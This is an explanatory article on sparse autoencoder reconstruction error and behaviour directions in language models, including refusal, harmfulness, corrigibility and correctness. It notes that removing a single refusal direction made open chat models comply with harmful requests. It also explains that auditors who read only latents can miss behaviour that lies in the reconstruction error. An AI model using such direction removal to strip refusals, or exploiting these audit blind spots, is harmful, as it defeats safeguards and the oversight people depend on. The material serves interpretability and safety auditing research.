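# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error and the directions behind model behaviour

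## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is a behaviour direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the vector of numbers from one point in the model's computation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a very long learned list. Many of these directions have a meaning that a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code, which is why SAEs became a standard tool for studying language models from 2023 on. The rebuilt vector almost never matches the original exactly, and the missing part may include the direction an investigator is looking for, such as the one that marks a request as harmful or the one that makes the model refuse it.

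### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. An activation is that vector at one layer and one token position. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector but adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at token i as two additions:

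x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention block, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from its final value. Every layer reads from this total, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

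Individual entries of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. This would work because only a few concepts are present in any one passage. The design of an SAE is based on this hypothesis. It has far more directions than the activation has entries, and it can use only a few of them at a time.

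### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for an activation. The SAE computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder gives each latent (each unit of the SAE) a raw score, and the function f sets most of the scores to zero. The result is z, the list of activation strengths. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, then sums these products and adds a fixed offset b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂. The columns of W_dec together form the dictionary.

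Designs differ mainly in f. A ReLU encoder sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive scores unchanged. A TopK encoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold for each latent and keeps only the scores that exceed their thresholds, setting the rest to zero. Given the scores 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, ReLU leaves three latents active, TopK with k = 1 leaves one, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 leaves two.

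Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, give in a general form. Leaving out the auxiliary terms that some designs add, it is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

averaged over a large sample of activations. The squared error rewards a faithful copy. S(z) charges for the use of latents, and λ sets the price. ReLU SAEs usually take S to be the sum of the activation strengths (the L1 norm), JumpReLU SAEs charge for the number of active latents, and TopK SAEs need no charge at all since k already fixes that number. Without some such limit the exercise would be pointless: as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out, reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation.

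Training with this loss therefore reduces accuracy to gain sparsity, sometimes introducing error where none was necessary. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives an example with one latent. Suppose the latent points in exactly the right direction, the true strength is 1, and the L1 penalty has weight λ = 1. Training then minimises (1 − z)² + z, where z is the latent's activation. The minimum is at z = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs only half the true strength. This effect, called shrinkage, is one reason researchers moved to other designs.

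The reconstruction error is whatever the SAE leaves behind:

ε = x − x̂, and therefore x = x̂ + ε

The identity holds exactly for every token and every SAE because it just rearranges the definition of ε. Even a useless SAE that always output zero would satisfy it, with ε = x. The identity is useful for accounting for the whole activation, since anything missing from x̂ must be in ε. For example, if an activation is (4, 3, 1) and two active latents reconstruct it as (4, 3, 0), then ε = (0, 0, 1), which has 1/26, or about 4%, of the activation's squared length. Interpretability researchers often call this remainder dark matter, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the literature uses the name for several quantities that can't be converted into one another.

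### Three numbers that describe an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. If four tokens have 2, 3, 1 and 2 active latents, L0 is 2. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and each had an L0 below 300.

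Explained variance compares the error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and the average squared error is 35, the FVU is 0.35 and the explained variance is 65%. Templeton and colleagues report explained variance of "at least 65%" for their three SAEs. The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so a low-variance direction can be missing from x̂ with little effect on the score, however important it is to the model's behaviour.

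Cross-entropy recovered tries to measure importance to the model instead. Cross-entropy is the loss on which language models train: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, in units called nats. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual protocol, which takes three runs over the same text. One run leaves the model alone, one puts x̂ in the place of the activation, and one puts a vector of zeros there. The score is

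(CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

and equals 1 if the reconstruction costs the model nothing and 0 if it is no better than zeros. Other papers use the same formula under the name "loss recovered".

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the increase in loss from substituting reconstructions in nine models. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, cross-entropy rises by 0.089 nats, from 3.107 to 3.196, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 8.5%. The comparison doesn't include the zero run, but if substituting zeros raised the loss to 12 nats, for example, the score would be (12 − 3.196) / (12 − 3.107), or 99%.

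That score looks close to perfect, but it is high mostly because the zero baseline has a loss of 12 nats. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so nearly any reconstruction does much better. With a milder baseline that left the loss at 5 nats, the same SAE with the same 0.089 would score 95%. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 scores 98.2% against the zero baseline. Yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions has the loss of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and Gao and colleagues prefer to report that second figure. Some researchers use the mean activation instead of zeros, which is a harder baseline to beat, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores that use different baselines.

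Even with a better baseline, the score would still be an average. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* takes the mean over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly ordinary text. Predicting the next word of such text seldom depends on whether the model would refuse a request, so an SAE could plausibly drop the refusal direction altogether and keep its score. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, accordingly treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but not sufficient test.

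### Behaviour directions

A behaviour direction is a direction in activation space along which examples with and without a behaviour differ, or one that changes the behaviour when added to or removed from the activations. The best-studied example is the direction for refusing harmful requests.

The simpler is the difference of means. Run the model on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

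r = (mean of x over harmful instructions) − (mean of x over harmless instructions)

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 instructions of each kind. They computed r at every layer and at each of the template tokens that a chat model's format places after the user's words, which gave them many candidates. They then tested every candidate on further instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change to the model. This selection step is important because the subtraction alone contrasts harmful with harmless text, so r may pick up topic or phrasing along with anything related to refusal.

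Another way to find a behaviour direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled activations. A logistic probe estimates the probability of the behaviour from an activation x as σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to the labels, and the weight vector w serves as the direction.

The difference of means and a probe can give different directions for the same behaviour. Suppose that one entry of the activation is higher by 1 on harmful requests but also carries a lot of noise, while another entry carries the same noise and no information about harm. The difference between the two class averages is (1, 0). A probe is trained to tell the classes apart, and it does better by subtracting the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). An SAE that reconstructs the first entry well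 and the second badly would preserve the difference of means but damage the probe direction, so a claim about a behaviour direction should include the method used to find it.

### Predicting a behaviour and driving it

A direction predicts a behaviour if projecting activations onto it separates the examples that have the behaviour from those that lack it. It drives the behaviour if changing the activations along it changes what the model does. The difference of means and the probe both establish prediction, on the examples that went into them. Driving takes an intervention. Arditi and colleagues used two, adding r to the activations (a form of steering) and removing it. With u for the vector r scaled to length 1, removal is

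x′ = x − (u·x) u

which sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest of the activation as it was. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removal made the models comply with harmful requests that they had refused, and addition made them refuse harmless ones, in one case a question about the health benefits of yoga.

A direction often predicts a behaviour without driving it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing. They also describe an experiment on single neurons that detect French text, which shows that a neuron can be a good detector even when the model depends on it very little. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

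More than one direction can drive refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took differences of means at two places in the prompt. The activation at the last token of the user's instruction mostly reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template, mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Typical test prompts can't separate the two, because the model refuses nearly everything harmful and accepts nearly everything harmless. The difference appeared in harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

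Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. This suggests that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction produces a refusal without changing that judgement, and an SAE might preserve only one of them.

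A model can have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks a capability, and found that the directions were geometrically distinct. Steering along any of them had much the same effect. The paper's SAE analysis suggests that all 11 kinds share a core set of latents and that each kind also has latents of its own. "The refusal direction" is still reasonable shorthand for a direction that works for steering, as long as it isn't taken to be the whole mechanism.

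### What an auditor sees

Someone auditing a model for dangerous tendencies has good reason to start with its latents, because a dictionary provides candidates that nobody had to think of in advance. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content, and changing the strengths of these latents changed the model's output. They caution against reading much into the existence of such latents, because a model can represent lying without tending to lie.

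The absence of a latent doesn't establish the absence of the behaviour either. Latents describe only x̂, so an auditor who reads only latents misses whatever is in ε. For any direction w, the reading on the activation is w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε, and the dictionary shows only the first term. In the example above, where (4, 3, 1) became (4, 3, 0), suppose the behaviour direction is (0, 0, 1). The SAE has rebuilt 96% of the activation's squared length, but the reading along the behaviour direction has dropped from 1 to 0, and neither of the two active latents reveals the loss. The model's later layers still receive (4, 3, 1).

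## How much of a behaviour direction lies outside the reconstruction?

Each activation is the sum of its SAE reconstruction and an error. The same is true of class averages, and so of the difference between two class means. With the activations for two classes of examples and an SAE for that layer, you can calculate how much of the direction the SAE keeps without inspecting individual latents.

### Splitting the difference of means

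Write Δ for the difference of means between examples with and without the behaviour. Every activation in both classes satisfies

x = W_dec z + b_dec + ε

Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

Δ = W_dec (z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (b_dec − b_dec) + (ε̄₊ − ε̄₋)

The bars stand for averages, the plus sign for examples with the behaviour and the minus sign for examples without it. The decoder bias adds the same offset to every reconstruction, so it cancels. The first term is the difference of means taken over the reconstructions instead of the activations. Calling it Δ̂ leaves

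Δ = Δ̂ + (ε̄₊ − ε̄₋)

The part of the direction outside the reconstruction is therefore the difference in average error between the two classes. The size of the errors alone does not determine this difference. If an SAE drops the same 10-unit component from every activation, harmful or harmless, its errors are large but Δ̂ is unaffected. If it drops a component that averages 1 unit on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, its errors are small but Δ̂ is missing that component of Δ.

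### Three measures of the loss

Three numbers describe how Δ̂ compares with Δ:

cosine = Δ̂·Δ / (|Δ̂| |Δ|)

relative squared error = |Δ − Δ̂|² / |Δ|²

retained share = Δ̂·Δ / |Δ|²

The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors, while the relative squared error also counts differences in length. The retained share is the fraction of the gap along Δ that remains in the reconstructions, and one minus this share is the fraction in the error. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the refusal direction in a small chat model, used the cosine and a relative squared error to compare SAEs trained on web text with SAEs trained on chats.

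Suppose Δ = (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. The table gives the three measures for different reconstructions of it.

| Δ̂ | Cosine | Relative squared error | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| (2, 1.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (4, 3, 5) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With Δ̂ = (4, 0, 0), the SAE has missed one component, and all three measures reflect the loss. With Δ̂ = (2, 1.5, 0), it has halved every component. The cosine is still 1, although half of the difference between the classes is in the error. Shrinkage could produce this pattern, and the cosine alone can't detect it. With Δ̂ = (4, 3, 5), the SAE has kept all of Δ but added a difference between the classes that isn't in the activations. The retained share is 1, and only the other two measures detect the added difference.

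The three measures are linked. If g is the length of Δ̂ divided by the length of Δ, then

retained share = g × cosine

relative squared error = 1 − 2 × (retained share) + g²

so a paper that reports the cosine together with g has reported everything. The same algebra gives a useful bound: even if one is free to rescale Δ̂ by any factor, the relative squared error cannot fall below 1 − cosine². A cosine of 0.9 sounds close to perfect but leaves at least 19% of the squared length of Δ unaccounted for.

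The retained share also breaks down by latent. Latent j, with decoder direction d_j, contributes

(z̄₊ⱼ − z̄₋ⱼ)(d_j·Δ) / |Δ|²

and these contributions add up to the total. For example, take a latent whose average strength is 3 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, with a unit-length decoder direction at cosine 0.5 to a Δ of length 5. It contributes 2 × 2.5 / 25, or 20%. Contributions can be negative, and so can the total, if the reconstructions reverse the gap between the classes.

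For a behaviour direction w from another source, such as the weights of a probe, the corresponding retained share is (w·Δ̂) / (w·Δ). This can be quite different from the share for Δ itself. In the first row of the table, the SAE retains 64% of Δ but none of the gap along w = (0, 1, 0). Both shares measure the gap between class averages, so neither shows whether a probe could still distinguish the classes.

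Δ is estimated from a finite sample of prompts, so it contains some sampling noise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* recomputes the direction for each kind of refusal from fresh samples of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts, and the directions from different samples have an average cosine between 0.96 and 0.99. If the noise is independent across samples, it makes up roughly 1 to 4% of each estimate's squared length. With so few prompts, a difference of one or two percentage points between SAEs would be hard to interpret unless both were run on the same prompts.

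### Why explained variance does not answer the question

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, of which 1 lies along the behaviour direction. An SAE that reproduces everything except the component along that direction has an explained variance of 99% and a retained share of zero.

The lost component could perfectly separate examples that have the behaviour from those that don't. If half the examples have it, and nothing else varies along the direction, a variance of 1 means that one class sits at +1 and the other at −1. The reconstructions don't separate the two classes along this direction at all.

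One per cent of the variance is a lot for one direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so the average direction accounts for about 0.04%. Researchers also usually compute explained variance on general text, where the behaviour may be rare. If one passage in a thousand has the behaviour and the class averages are still 2 units apart, the gap contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 2², or about 0.004 units of variance. If the total variance is 100 units, a reconstruction that missed only this gap would still explain about 99.996% of it.

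A low explained variance doesn't imply that any of Δ is lost either. An SAE with an explained variance of 65% could retain all of Δ, provided its reconstruction error has the same mean in both classes.

### Projecting onto the whole dictionary

Projecting Δ onto the span of the decoder directions, without using the activations, normally can't show how much of Δ lies outside the reconstruction. The span is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding and subtracting multiples of those directions. A dictionary with far more directions than the space has dimensions, which *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) calls overcomplete, normally spans the whole space. When it does, the projection gives a share of 100% for any vector, including the refusal direction, the correctness direction and a list of random numbers.

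The SAE can't use most of these combinations, because only a few latents are active on a token, none can have a negative strength, and the encoder has to select them from the activation. Suppose a dictionary in the plane has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one latent may be active. The two directions span the plane, but the SAE's best reconstruction of (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. Dictionary coverage here means coverage under such limits.

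### The best-matching latent and the cosine expected by chance

Another common approach is to search the dictionary for the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with Δ. This number needs a baseline, because the best of many thousands of random directions will match anything to some degree. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, and the largest of N such cosines falls a little below

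√(2 ln N / d)

For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, a common SAE size for Gemma-2-2B, this comes to about 0.09, so a best match of 0.09 is no evidence that the dictionary has a latent for the behaviour.

Even that baseline is probably too low. Δ and the decoder directions both derive from activations, which vary much more along some directions than others, so they are more likely to line up than random vectors are. If these vectors were spread evenly over only 300 dimensions, the formula would give 0.25. A fairer baseline would use the same model and dictionary, take differences of means between arbitrary groups of prompts, and record the highest cosine between each difference and any decoder direction.

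*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives an example of how to read such a figure. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but is trained on two models at once, here to find what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on risky financial advice also made it misbehave in unrelated areas. The paper compares the latent most associated with this misbehaviour to known directions for personas, which are characters a model can adopt. The latent's cosine is 0.171 with the direction for a toxic persona and 0.175 with the direction for a refusal persona, both the highest of any latent in the crosscoder.

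The activations of Qwen-2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so the best match among a million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 by the formula. The latent's cosine of 0.175 with the persona direction is well above this simplest chance level, and the match is more credible because the paper had already picked out the latent as important on other grounds. But the latent on its own accounts for about 3% of the persona direction's squared length. The other 97% may be spread over other latents, so this figure doesn't show how much of the direction the crosscoder has captured.

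A direction that an SAE retains completely can have a low best cosine. If Δ is an equal sum of 25 latents at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of only 0.2 with it. A high cosine also doesn't show that the latent is active when the behaviour occurs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions places no constraint on the similarity of their activation patterns, even in an SAE with perfect reconstruction. A latent can therefore point exactly along Δ, with a cosine of 1, but be inactive on every harmful request and contribute nothing to the retained share.

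### Feeding a steering vector into the encoder

A steering vector is in the same space as the activations, so it is technically possible to put it through the SAE as though it were an activation and read off the active latents. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this on a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and an openly available SAE for layer 14, where steering worked best.

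The vector itself was a difference of means. Each of 340 multiple-choice questions appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the corrigible answer and once by the letter of the other answer. Mayne and colleagues subtracted the activation at the second answer letter from the activation at the first and averaged over the questions. They then put the result through the encoder. As a control, they did the same with a vector of zeros, which contains no information about corrigibility or anything else. These are the latents that appeared in the top five for both inputs:

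| Latent | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Four of the corrigibility vector's top five latents are also in the top five for the zero vector. The exception is latent 12695, which has a strength of 22.64. Latent 4888 is one of the four shared latents, so it would be wrong to interpret it as a component of corrigibility when it reflects the SAE's own settings.

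The cause is the encoder bias b_enc, which training fits to full activations. The difference x between two activations is much shorter than either, so W_enc x is small and the bias determines which latents become active. Mayne and colleagues found that the corrigibility vector's length was outside the range of the layer's activation lengths on 200,000 tokens of text.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Activations have default components that are present whatever the prompt, and the encoder bias compensates for them. On random text, activations are on average strongly negative along the direction of latent 4888, and the SAE offsets this with a bias of 86.20, which brings the latent's score near zero. Subtracting one activation from another to create a steering vector removes the default component, since both have it, but the encoder still adds the bias. In simplified numbers,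 the latent's score is −86 + 86 = 0 for an ordinary activation and 0 + 86 = 86 for the difference between two ordinary activations. Multiplying the difference by 20 still gives 20 × 0 + 86 = 86.

Another problem is that an SAE can only add its decoder directions, while a difference between classes normally requires subtracting some of them too. Among the latents active on either kind of prompt, Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% were more active on the prompts with the non-corrigible answer. The correct decomposition gives these latents negative coefficients, but the encoder gives them zero.

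Sometimes the missing negative coefficient shows up as a positive coefficient on a different latent. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible prompts and inactive on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector has a large negative component along it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its cosine with latent 14004 is −0.82, so subtracting 10 units along latent 14004 adds 8.2 units along latent 3517. The encoder therefore gave latent 3517 a positive activation, and an investigator would have wrongly attributed corrigibility to it.

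These results may explain some earlier disappointments. Mayne and colleagues describe earlier work that decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into a mixture of relevant and irrelevant latents, where removing the irrelevant ones sometimes improved the steering. In other work, vectors that induced tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation performed much worse after passing through an SAE. Some of that loss could come from giving the SAE the wrong kind of input, so it isn't a fair measure of what the SAE loses on real activations.

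As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues propose putting each activation through the SAE separately and subtracting afterwards, which gives W_dec(z̄₊ − z̄₋), or Δ̂. Every input is then a real activation, and the coefficients can have either sign. They point out the drawback that each difference now includes errors from two reconstructions. This isn't a problem when the purpose is to measure the loss, because the difference in those errors between the classes is the quantity of interest.

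Other methods keep the decoder directions but replace the encoder with an optimisation that finds the few latents that best fit the vector. This avoids the problem with the encoder bias. The optimisation must still allow negative coefficients, and it may have several equally good solutions where two latents point in nearly opposite directions. It also measures how well a few latents could express Δ when selected by optimisation, rather than how well the encoder's selection expresses it.

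Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, go further and train a small new SAE, with no decoder bias, on differences between activations. They get these differences by pairing each activation from one dataset with its nearest neighbour in another and subtracting. One of their contrasts is between unsafe and safe responses. Because the SAE is trained on differences, they are its normal input, and it can learn separate latents for a direction and its opposite. But the person training such an SAE must choose the contrast beforehand, so its success on a given behaviour is no evidence about a general-purpose SAE of the kind an auditor would use to look for unforeseen behaviours.

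### Refusal: cosines of 0.85 to 0.97

Few published measurements cover real behaviours, and none of those below uses the three measures exactly as given above. The highest figures come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, whose 11 refusal directions are all differences of means.

The paper's SAE experiments use Gemma-2-9B-it, with SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31, and a Llama 8B model with an SAE at one late layer. The researchers read the activation at the token immediately before the model's response, when it is about to refuse or answer. To find the latents for a kind of refusal, they counted how often each latent was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. They ranked the latents by the difference between these two rates and called the top-ranked ones refusal latents.

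They then took each prompt, discarded all its latents except the refusal latents, and added up what remained:

r̂(x) = sum of zⱼ(x) dⱼ over the refusal latents j

The reported figure is the cosine between r̂(x) and the refusal direction, averaged over prompts, with one value for each kind of refusal and no breakdown by model or layer. The last column below applies the earlier bound. It shows the average of 1 − cosine², calculated from the published means and standard deviations, which is the fraction of the direction's squared length that r̂(x) does not capture even at the best possible scale.

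| Kind of refusal | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Squared length missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.971 | 0.039 | 6% |
| XSTest, a set for testing needless refusals | 0.969 | 0.017 | 6% |
| Help with crimes | 0.952 | 0.033 | 9% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.945 | 0.035 | 11% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.928 | 0.037 | 14% |
| Hate speech | 0.925 | 0.052 | 14% |
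| General safety prompts (WildGuardMix) | 0.918 | 0.054 | 15% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 0.898 | 0.076 | 19% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.886 | 0.066 | 21% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.853 | 0.096 | 26% |
| Requests with safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 0.849 | 0.209 | 24% |

Of the five kinds of prompt drawn from the CoCoNot dataset, one has the highest mean cosine and the other four have the lowest, so the type of dataset doesn't explain the variation by itself. The large standard deviation for CoCoNot's safety prompts suggests that the refusal latents fit some of these prompts well and others badly.

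These cosines are good evidence that the SAEs have latents pointing largely along the refusal directions, but they don't measure the retained share. Cosines ignore length, so r̂(x) could be half as long as it should be and the table would look the same. The harmless class also isn't subtracted, so the sum r̂(x) contains the full strength of each refusal latent on the prompt, including any part that would be equally strong on a harmless prompt and would cancel in Δ̂.

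It is hard to tell whether the cosine between Δ and Δ̂ would be higher or lower. Averaging over prompts before comparing removes the peculiarities of individual prompts, which should raise the cosine. Including the other latents would bring in parts of the direction that the selection left out, but also any spurious differences that the SAE introduces. The selection keeps only latents that are active more often on refused prompts, so it leaves out the latents that the refusal direction subtracts. In Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility experiment, about half of the relevant latents were subtracted. Such latents either matter much less for refusal or add little to the direction's length despite their number.

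When the researchers steered with random sets of latents, refusal changed much less than when they steered with the refusal latents. A similar control would help for the cosine, since any sum of active latents is likely to overlap somewhat with a direction in that layer. This control would use random sets of the latents that are active at the same token.

### Correctness: more than half of the gap in the error

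Li, Yue and Gao (2026) report a very different figure in *SelectTTRL*, a paper about choosing which test questions a model should practise on. They built a correctness direction for Qwen3-8B from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model read each question with a correct and an incorrect option, followed by the letter of one of them. The direction v is the average difference between the activations at the two letters, scaled to length 1.

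To score a new answer, Li and colleagues take the cosine between v and the activation at the point where the final answer ends. They call the score COS. Since x = W_dec z + b_dec + ε, the score splits exactly into three parts:

COS = (W_dec z)·v / |x| + b_dec·v / |x| + ε·v / |x|

They applied this to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. They left out answers that reached the length limit, took the five questions with the highest scores and the five with the lowest, and compared the averages.

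| Part of the score | Five highest | Five lowest | Difference | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 0.0797 | 0.0550 | 0.0247 | 47.6% |
| Decoder bias | 0.0529 | 0.0554 | −0.0025 | −4.8% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0468 | 0.0171 | 0.0296 | 57.2% |
| Total | 0.1793 | 0.1276 | 0.0518 | 100% |

The decoder bias doesn't cancel here as it does in Δ, because the score divides each activation by its length. The bias is the same vector every time, so its smaller contribution in the high-scoring group must mean that the activations there are about 5% longer on average. Correcting both groups for this difference makes the bias cancel and leaves roughly 47% of the gap in the latents and 53% in the error. The normalisation therefore doesn't account for the result.

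The error makes up only about 13% of the score in the low-scoring group and 26% in the high-scoring group, but it accounts for more than half of the difference between the groups. An investigator who looked only at the error's share of a typical score would have greatly underestimated the loss.

The 57.2% should be read with caution, and not only because it comes from ten questions. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by score, not by whether the answers were right. Even if the error contributed only noise to the score, the five highest-scoring questions would tend to be those where the noise was positive, and the five lowest those where it was negative, so the error would still account for part of the gap. The decomposition shows where differences in the score come from, not where information about correctness lies.

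The score carries some of that information. Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME 2024 question and split them in half. Scores from one half had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.61 with accuracy in the other. Correct answers also scored 0.051 higher than incorrect ones on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.064. Splitting that gap into contributions from the latents, bias and error would come much closer to measuring a retained share for correctness.

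The other reason is that v comes from short multiple-choice questions, while the scored activations come from the ends of long mathematical solutions. The result concerns how the SAE handles the gap along v in this setting. The share could be higher or lower for a direction computed from the mathematical answers.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The cosine of 0.95 for refusal and the retained share of 47.6% for correctness don't show that SAEs preserve the refusal direction better, because the retained share equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the reconstructed direction's length to the original's. If the reconstructed direction for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.952 with the original but were half as long, its retained share would also be 47.6%. This example is hypothetical, and the JumpReLU design used for refusal should limit shrinkage. But the refusal study doesn't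 report the length ratio, so the two results could in principle reflect the same loss.

The choice of latents and examples also favours refusal. The refusal study picked latents for their association with refusal and measured how well they aligned with the direction, which leaves out anything spurious that the rest of the reconstruction might add. Li and colleagues used the whole reconstruction and counted everything it missed as error. The refusal study also drew its directions and test prompts from the same kinds of request, while the correctness direction had to generalise from trivia to mathematics.

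The gap may reflect a real difference between the behaviours. Refusals tend to follow recognisable kinds of request, and a latent for "request for illegal content" would already cover part of the direction. It is less obvious what recurring pattern in text would give an SAE a latent for "this proof is right". This guess is plausible, but the two studies also differ in model, layer, token position and SAE, and any of these could produce a gap of this size. Testing it would require measuring both behaviours in one model with one SAE at one layer, grouping the examples by what the model did, and reporting both the cosine and the ratio of lengths.

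## What is in the reconstruction error, and does the model use it?

The correctness experiment suggests that at least one direction falls partly into the reconstruction error. Losing the error would matter little if it were random noise, since noise doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A more general way to test whether the model uses the error is to remove it while the model runs and measure how much the predictions change. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, did this and found that removing the error harms predictions more than the error's size would suggest.

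### Gurnee's substitution test

Gurnee's March 2024 post used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and openly available SAEs for its residual stream. One layer at a time, Gurnee replaced each activation x with either its reconstruction x̂ or a random point as far from x as x̂ is. For example, if x = (4, 3) and x̂ = (4, 2), the distance is 1, so the random point could be anywhere on the circle of radius 1 around (4, 3).

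To compare the model's next-token predictions before and after the replacement, Gurnee used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

P is the original model's distribution over the next token, and Q is the distribution after the replacement. The divergence is zero if no probability changes. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction's divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random point's, depending on the layer, and the reconstruction raised the cross-entropy loss 2 to 4 times as much. If only the size of an error mattered, the two replacements would give similar values.

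The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee had expected this, because replacing one block's output changes a single contribution to the residual stream, while replacing the residual stream changes the sum of the contributions from all earlier layers.

SAE reconstructions might cause more divergence than random replacements because their errors at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up, while random errors don't. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token in each of 16,000 passages. Divergence fell for both kinds of replacement, but at that token it was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for the random replacement. The whole distribution of divergences was higher for reconstructions, so outliers don't explain the higher average. But when Gurnee compared single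 reconstructions with 500 random points each, many caused about as much divergence as a typical random point, while others caused far more.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tend to return vectors that are too short, so Gurnee also corrected for length. The gap remained, and Gurnee concluded that this shrinkage was not the cause. A reader objected that correcting the length of the whole vector doesn't necessarily correct each latent's strength. Suppose two perpendicular latents should have strengths 4 and 1, and the SAE gives 3.5 and 0.5. Scaling the result to the original vector's length gives about 4.1 and 0.6, so the weaker latent is still about 40% too low.

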